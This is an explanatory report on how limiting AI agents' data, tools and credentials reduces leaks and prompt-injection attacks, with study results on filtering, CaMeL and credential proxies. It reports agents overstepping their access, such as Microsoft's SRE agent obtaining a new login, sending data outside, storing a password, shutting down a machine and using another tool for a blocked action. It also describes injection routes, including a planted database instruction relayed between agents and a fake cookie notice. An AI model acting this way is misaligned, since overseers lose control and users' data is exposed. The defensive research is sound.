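Private plans are harder to classify. An agent might infer from months of emails that a company is about to change banks. But if the finance director chose the new bank this morning and has told nobody, there may be no evidence of which one she chose.

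An agent can also partly predict the present state of a network, but its knowledge goes out of date. It may know of a flaw in a common program but not whether a particular hospital installed the patch last night. It can find out by trying to exploit the flaw, but this requires a connection and may trigger an alert.

The routes to large-scale harm depend on such facts to very different degrees:

| Route | What reasoning from public material might supply | What someone still has to observe |
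|---|---|---|
| Reading encrypted messages | A flaw in the encryption | The intercepted messages |
| Shutting down a power grid | Flaws in common control software | The operator's equipment, its connections and their current state |
| Emptying a company's accounts | How such companies approve payments | Credentials, limits and the people who approve |
| Developing a biological weapon | Scientific hypotheses | Whether they work in a laboratory |
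| Spreading malicious software widely | A flaw in a popular program | Very little in advance, since the software can test each machine it reaches |

Withholding information probably protects best against the attacks on a grid or a company's accounts, because those attacks depend on many local facts that change. It protects worst against software that spreads by itself, which needs a connection much more than advance knowledge of any one target. In the other cases, an agent working with a person who already has the messages or the laboratory may not need to observe anything itself.

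## How can an agent's view be narrowed, and what does that cost?

An agent's view can be narrowed when a developer chooses the training data, when a task begins, when the agent reads something a stranger wrote, and when it uses a password or a network. In tests, software-enforced limits stopped most of the leaks and attacks they targeted, while instructions to the agent did much worse. The loss in the agent's performance ranged from nothing measurable to more than two-fifths, and it tended to be largest when nobody could predict what the agent would need.

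### Leaving knowledge out of training

Permissions can't remove what a model learned in training, but a developer can remove text from the training data before the model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

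Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and accepted the document if it contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those about the dangerous subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the first stage.

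O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format, where they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

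The effect of filtering also lasted through further training, which anyone who downloads an open model can do. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The researchers had hoped that adding false biology to the training data would strengthen the effect, but it often raised the models' scores instead.

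But the filtered models could use the missing information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. An agent with a search tool might find that abstract itself, so the protection from filtering depends on what the agent can read.

A second technique, *circuit breaking*, disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject. It stopped models from using the abstracts, but no defence held when an attacker both supplied the abstracts and trained the model further. The researchers also see an advantage in this weakness, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers could put sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

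Filtering suits subjects that most users never need. It would work badly for the invoice agent, which must learn how invoice fraud works to recognise it. The models in the study were far smaller than today's leading ones, and a model that reasons better might infer some of the missing biology from what the filter left in.

### Giving an agent only what the task needs

The next chance to narrow the agent's view comes when the user assigns a task. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. The first, the *minimiser*, reads the task and the user's full profile and picks out the details the task requires. The second talks to the outside party and sees only those details. The minimiser finishes before the conversation starts, so the outside party can't influence its choice. If the task turns out to require more details, the agent has to ask the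 user.

The researchers tested this on eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or a doctor's appointment, with 20 invented users who each had 26 personal details. The outsider sometimes attacked by changing the apparent context. In one example, it claimed that it needed the user's data to save Earth from an alien invasion. The results under attack were:

| Model | Private details protected, ordinary agent | Private details protected, AirGapAgent | Appropriate details shared, ordinary agent | Appropriate details shared, AirGapAgent |
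|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45% | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Gemini Pro | 38% | 92% | 99% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 87% | 100% | 89% |
| Mistral Large | 35% | 91% | 96% | 90% |

AirGapAgent protected far more private data, but it also withheld some details needed for the task. This lowered its usefulness by 7 to 17 percentage points under attack, and by 1 to 10 points when the outsider asked ordinary questions. The models tested are old, and Gemini Ultra labelled which details were appropriate to share, which probably inflates its own scores.

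The protection also depended on how precisely the user described the task. When the minimiser knew only the general area, such as "health care" or "recommendations", it protected an average of 69% of private details in tests without an attack, down from 97%. For film recommendations, the share fell from 96% to 50%. An owner who tells an agent to "deal with the suppliers" gives a minimiser very little information about which details the task requires.

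Later systems apply the same idea to other kinds of data. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for agents that operate a computer screen. The program scores each item on the screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then removes unnecessary sensitive items before anything leaves the user's device. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant that first records who would receive each piece of information and why, then decides field by field what to share.

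Recent models still need this kind of help. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents broad access to applications such as email, documents and calendars. In one of the 936 tasks, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update about a job candidate, and it included a sensitive record from a background check. The agents could have completed every task without revealing anything protected, but their leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

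The tasks used wording that tends to encourage oversharing, so ordinary leak rates are probably lower. But the agents seem to leak consistently on particular tasks. Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by only 4 to 19 percentage points. If an agent with a 32.5% leak rate erred independently each time, that share would rise to 86%. An agent that overshares on a task will therefore probably do so again, and running it several times won't reveal many of its other mistakes. The agents protected credit card numbers much better than personal preferences, which suggests that they recognise obvious secrets but often misjudge whether an ordinary fact belongs in a particular email.

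### A short briefing with an open door

An owner can give an agent only a few carefully chosen facts and still leave everything else within its reach. Suppose a customer asks an agent to return a product and tells it the item, the purchase date and the reason. The shop's form asks for something else, which the agent can find in the customer's logged-in account. A person might leave the field blank. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents tend to look for the answer, pick up other private information along the way and submit some of that too, particularly when the form suggests that extra detail would help. This isn't a prompt injection, because the form needs no hidden instructions.

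Cheong and colleagues tested three agent programs with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the form had fields only for information the user had supplied, unauthorised disclosure fell by more than half. When told to use only authorised sources, the agents completed 30% of tasks and still disclosed something unauthorised in 77% of those, so they completed only about 7% of all tasks without a leak.

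A check just before submission did much better. It compared each field with what the task allowed and deleted anything else, which removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering the success rate any further. The check limits what the agent can send but doesn't change what it can read.

### Planning before reading

Filtering data by subject doesn't stop a prompt injection, because the malicious text may be in the very email the agent has to read. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, lets the agent use the email without letting the email choose its actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

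1. A *privileged* model reads the request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends him the reminder.
2. The software that runs the program fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A *quarantined* model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything even if the email tells it to.
4. The software labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
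5. Before sending, the software checks a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

If an attacker adds a line telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox, the agent won't forward it, because the program contains no forwarding step. The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, so the fifth step is needed. Willison's earlier design had this gap because it separated the two models but didn't track where each value came from. With tracking, an agent can have all three parts of his lethal trifecta and still be unable to send private data to a stranger.

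*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent hands work to several specialists. They ran 949 attacks on each model, with and without CaMeL protecting each agent:

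| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results came from separating planning from reading, since the researchers had switched off rules like the one about trusted recipients. The newest models resisted most of the attacks even without added defenses. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's score of zero, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. Other testers who adapted their attacks to each model have got past the defenses of every leading model they tried.

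On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL cut the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data. The program depends on details such as whether a search will return a list of names or a table, so the researchers had to add this information to every tool's description. Models that reason better lose less from this kind of narrowing, probably because they write better plans.

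Planning ahead is hardest for an agent that works from a screen, because a window may have moved or a pop-up may cover the button it needs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with a branch for each situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was never used. Even with these longer plans, agents kept at most 57% of the leading models' normal performance.

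An attacker can also steer such an agent into the wrong branch of its plan by giving it false information about which step comes next. If the plan includes closing cookie notices, for example, a fake notice inside an advertisement can lead the agent to a malicious website, even though the attacker hasn't added a step to the plan.

Some jobs don't fit the design because their instructions are in the untrusted text. The privileged model can't plan for "read my emails and do what they ask" without knowing what the requests are. Owners also have to write and update the rules, and Willison worries that people who get too many approval requests will start saying yes to all of them.

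### Passwords the agent never holds

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent looks for faults in companies' cloud systems and helps repair them, so it needs wide access. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe early failures that happened without anyone attacking the agent. It obtained a new login when its old one expired, and it sent a test image to an outside website because it had no tool for reading pictures. It also copied a customer's password into its memory, with a note never to use it, and shut down a machine after some of its safety checks had become unavailable.

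The developers concluded that they had to put the controls where the agent couldn't reach them. Microsoft now runs the agent's code on an isolated virtual machine, separate from the software that enforces the rules, and blocks outgoing connections unless a rule permits them. When a program there needs a password, it receives a placeholder. A *proxy*, a program outside the machine, checks the request and then replaces the placeholder with the real password. Each placeholder works for one tool call, one destination and one operation, and expires after a single use.

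This would have prevented the PocketOS accident in two ways. The agent couldn't have found a usable token in a stray file, and a credential issued for one operation wouldn't have worked for deleting a disk. It wouldn't have helped if the company had left another working password in a document, since the agent could still have read it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes such secrets from tool results before they reach the model.

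For now, the agent can read on its own, but it needs a person's approval for every change and can't delete anything. Approval limits how much work the agent saves. A single incident can involve hundreds of tool calls, and approving 300 of them at 20 seconds each would take an hour and forty minutes. Microsoft is therefore developing a separate check that scores each change by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is, so that low-risk changes can go ahead without approval. The agent is also limited by the permissions of the person using it, so a junior employee can't use the agent's access to do something that the employee's own account forbids.

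Microsoft gives no figures for how often these controls work or how much they slow the agent down, and it is still finding gaps. In one case, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool. Customers may also choose looser settings. An undated page of Microsoft's documentation lists unrestricted network access as the default, though Microsoft recommends that setting only for short-lived tests without sensitive data.

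Researchers at Brown University have built a prototype that sets limits for each tool call. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, first analyse a tool's code to find everything it might do, such as write a file or contact a website. A small sandbox inside the tool then enforces a rule for that particular call, for example that it may write only to the current project's folder. They compared four set-ups in three programming scenarios, each with a harmless version and a harmful one:

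| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox for all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a rule for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox did badly because the same action can be safe in one task and harmful in another. But there were only three scenarios, and the researchers supplied the correct rule for each call. In ordinary use, someone or something has to write those rules, which may be the hardest part.

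Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes permissions that shrink during a task. Silverlock's employer, Cloudflare, sells network security, and the proposal comes without test results. A finance agent might start with access to two ledgers, a payment company's website and an internal messaging channel. Once it asks for the ledger data, the software closes its connection to the payment company before releasing the data. It can still post its summary to the internal channel, but it has no outside route for leaking the ledgers. If $A_k$ is the agent's access after step $k$ and $R_k$ is whatever the policy removes next, then

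$$A_{k+1} = A_k \setminus R_k$$

Access can therefore only shrink, whereas an agent that collects stray credentials gains access as it works. The agent's own credential expires when the task ends, and any work that needs the lost access has to start as a new task. Silverlock admits that broad rules will also block harmless work.

### When less access makes an agent better

Narrowing an agent's view can improve its performance. Each tool's description takes up room in the context window, and a model can pick the wrong tool. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* cites a test in which a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed a query when it had 46 tools and succeeded when it had 19, although both sets fitted easily in its window. It also reports that every model on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use tools, did worse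 with several tools than with one.

One query to a small, old model is weak evidence, and larger models are better at ignoring tools they don't need. But the result is consistent with Chroma's finding that models answered better when given only the relevant parts of a chat history.

Microsoft's engineers found that their SRE agent's investigations improved immediately when it could read an application's source code, according to a post on Microsoft's community site. The agent also did better when they pointed it to the group of resources it was responsible for. Removing irrelevant material seems to help, but an owner often can't tell what is relevant until the work is under way, and removing relevant material hurts the agent's performance.

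### Needs that nobody can predict

A request in ordinary language doesn't specify which data it requires, and the exact needs may become clear only later. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the unsolved problems of limiting an agent's access to data. An agent that handles invoices usually needs the invoice, the order and the supplier's file. If the supplier disputes the amount, it may also need a delivery note, a contract and three months of emails.

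An owner can grant all of that access in advance, which makes the limits nearly meaningless, or make the agent ask each time, which takes the owner's attention. Refusing access can also backfire, because an agent without it may look for another route, as the SRE agent did when its login expired. If the owner withholds guidance along with passwords, the agent may do harm because it doesn't know the rules.

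### Harmless pieces that add up

Permissions that look safe one at a time can be dangerous together. Adam and colleagues describe a programmer who asks an agent to copy a settings file from another project, then to publish the new project online. If the settings file contains a secret key, publishing the project makes the key public. The researchers saw Claude Haiku 4.5 expose a key this way. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 tools can form 190 pairs, and the order of the steps can matter too.

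Dividing work among narrow agents has a similar weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One could read a database of job applicants, one could send messages, and the third coordinated them. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but an attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator treated the text as untrusted data and ignored the instruction. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as an order from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

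The researchers prove that protecting each agent separately can't, in general, protect a whole team if any tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that a planted instruction never reaches the part of the next agent that plans. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it. The remedy lowered success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

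Separate channels stop planted orders from spreading, but they don't by themselves stop agents from combining facts. If one agent can see the approval limits and another can see when the manager is away, a coordinator that receives both facts can work out when a fraudulent payment is least likely to be noticed. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, pooled far more information than that on their message board. To prevent such combinations, an owner would need rules about which facts may be used together and software that tracks those facts from agent to agent.

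### The pressure to grant more

Owners have commercial reasons to leave an agent's access wide. A company buys an agent to save work, and every refused access request creates more work. Silverlock notes that the people who set permissions may grant too much access simply to avoid support requests.

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organisation now lets AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49% could audit every action an agent takes. Most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet about a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as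 one of their two main controls, which made it the least chosen option.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, told Zorz that companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a workflow that is proving useful. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". Illumio sells software that limits what systems on a network can reach, so it benefits if companies accept this explanation. The survey answers support it, but they are managers' own accounts of their controls rather than the results of an inspection.

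### Who requires narrowing?

The clearest legal duty to narrow an agent's view comes from data protection law. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes that law's governing principles as data minimisation and purpose limitation, which mean that an organisation should collect, keep and disclose no more than a stated purpose requires. These rules cover personal data, so they would restrict an agent's access to personnel files but not to a server password or a list of spare parts. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* says companies often weaken these principles by getting people to click a consent button.

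Guidance written for agents covers more than personal data. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it. Cheong and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent standards in 2026 and asked the public about the security and privacy risks.

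The European Union's code of practice applies to developers of powerful general-purpose models, not to the companies that give agents their passwords. It lists a model's access to tools as a source of risk and filtering training data as a possible safeguard. But a developer may not know which mailbox a customer will connect to its model, so the code can do little to limit an agent's access at a particular company.

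AI companies' *frontier safety frameworks* start from what a model can do. The company tests whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if the model has reached that level or might have. O'Brien and colleagues give three examples from 2025. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached such a level. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Google warned that the next versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's threshold.

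Capability rules and access rules leave different gaps. A capability threshold is the same whether the model sees one invoice or a company's entire mailbox. Deleting PocketOS's database took no skill that these tests measure. A rule about access can stay unchanged when the owner replaces the model with a much stronger one that can get around it. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement takes account of both a model's capability and its access to tools.
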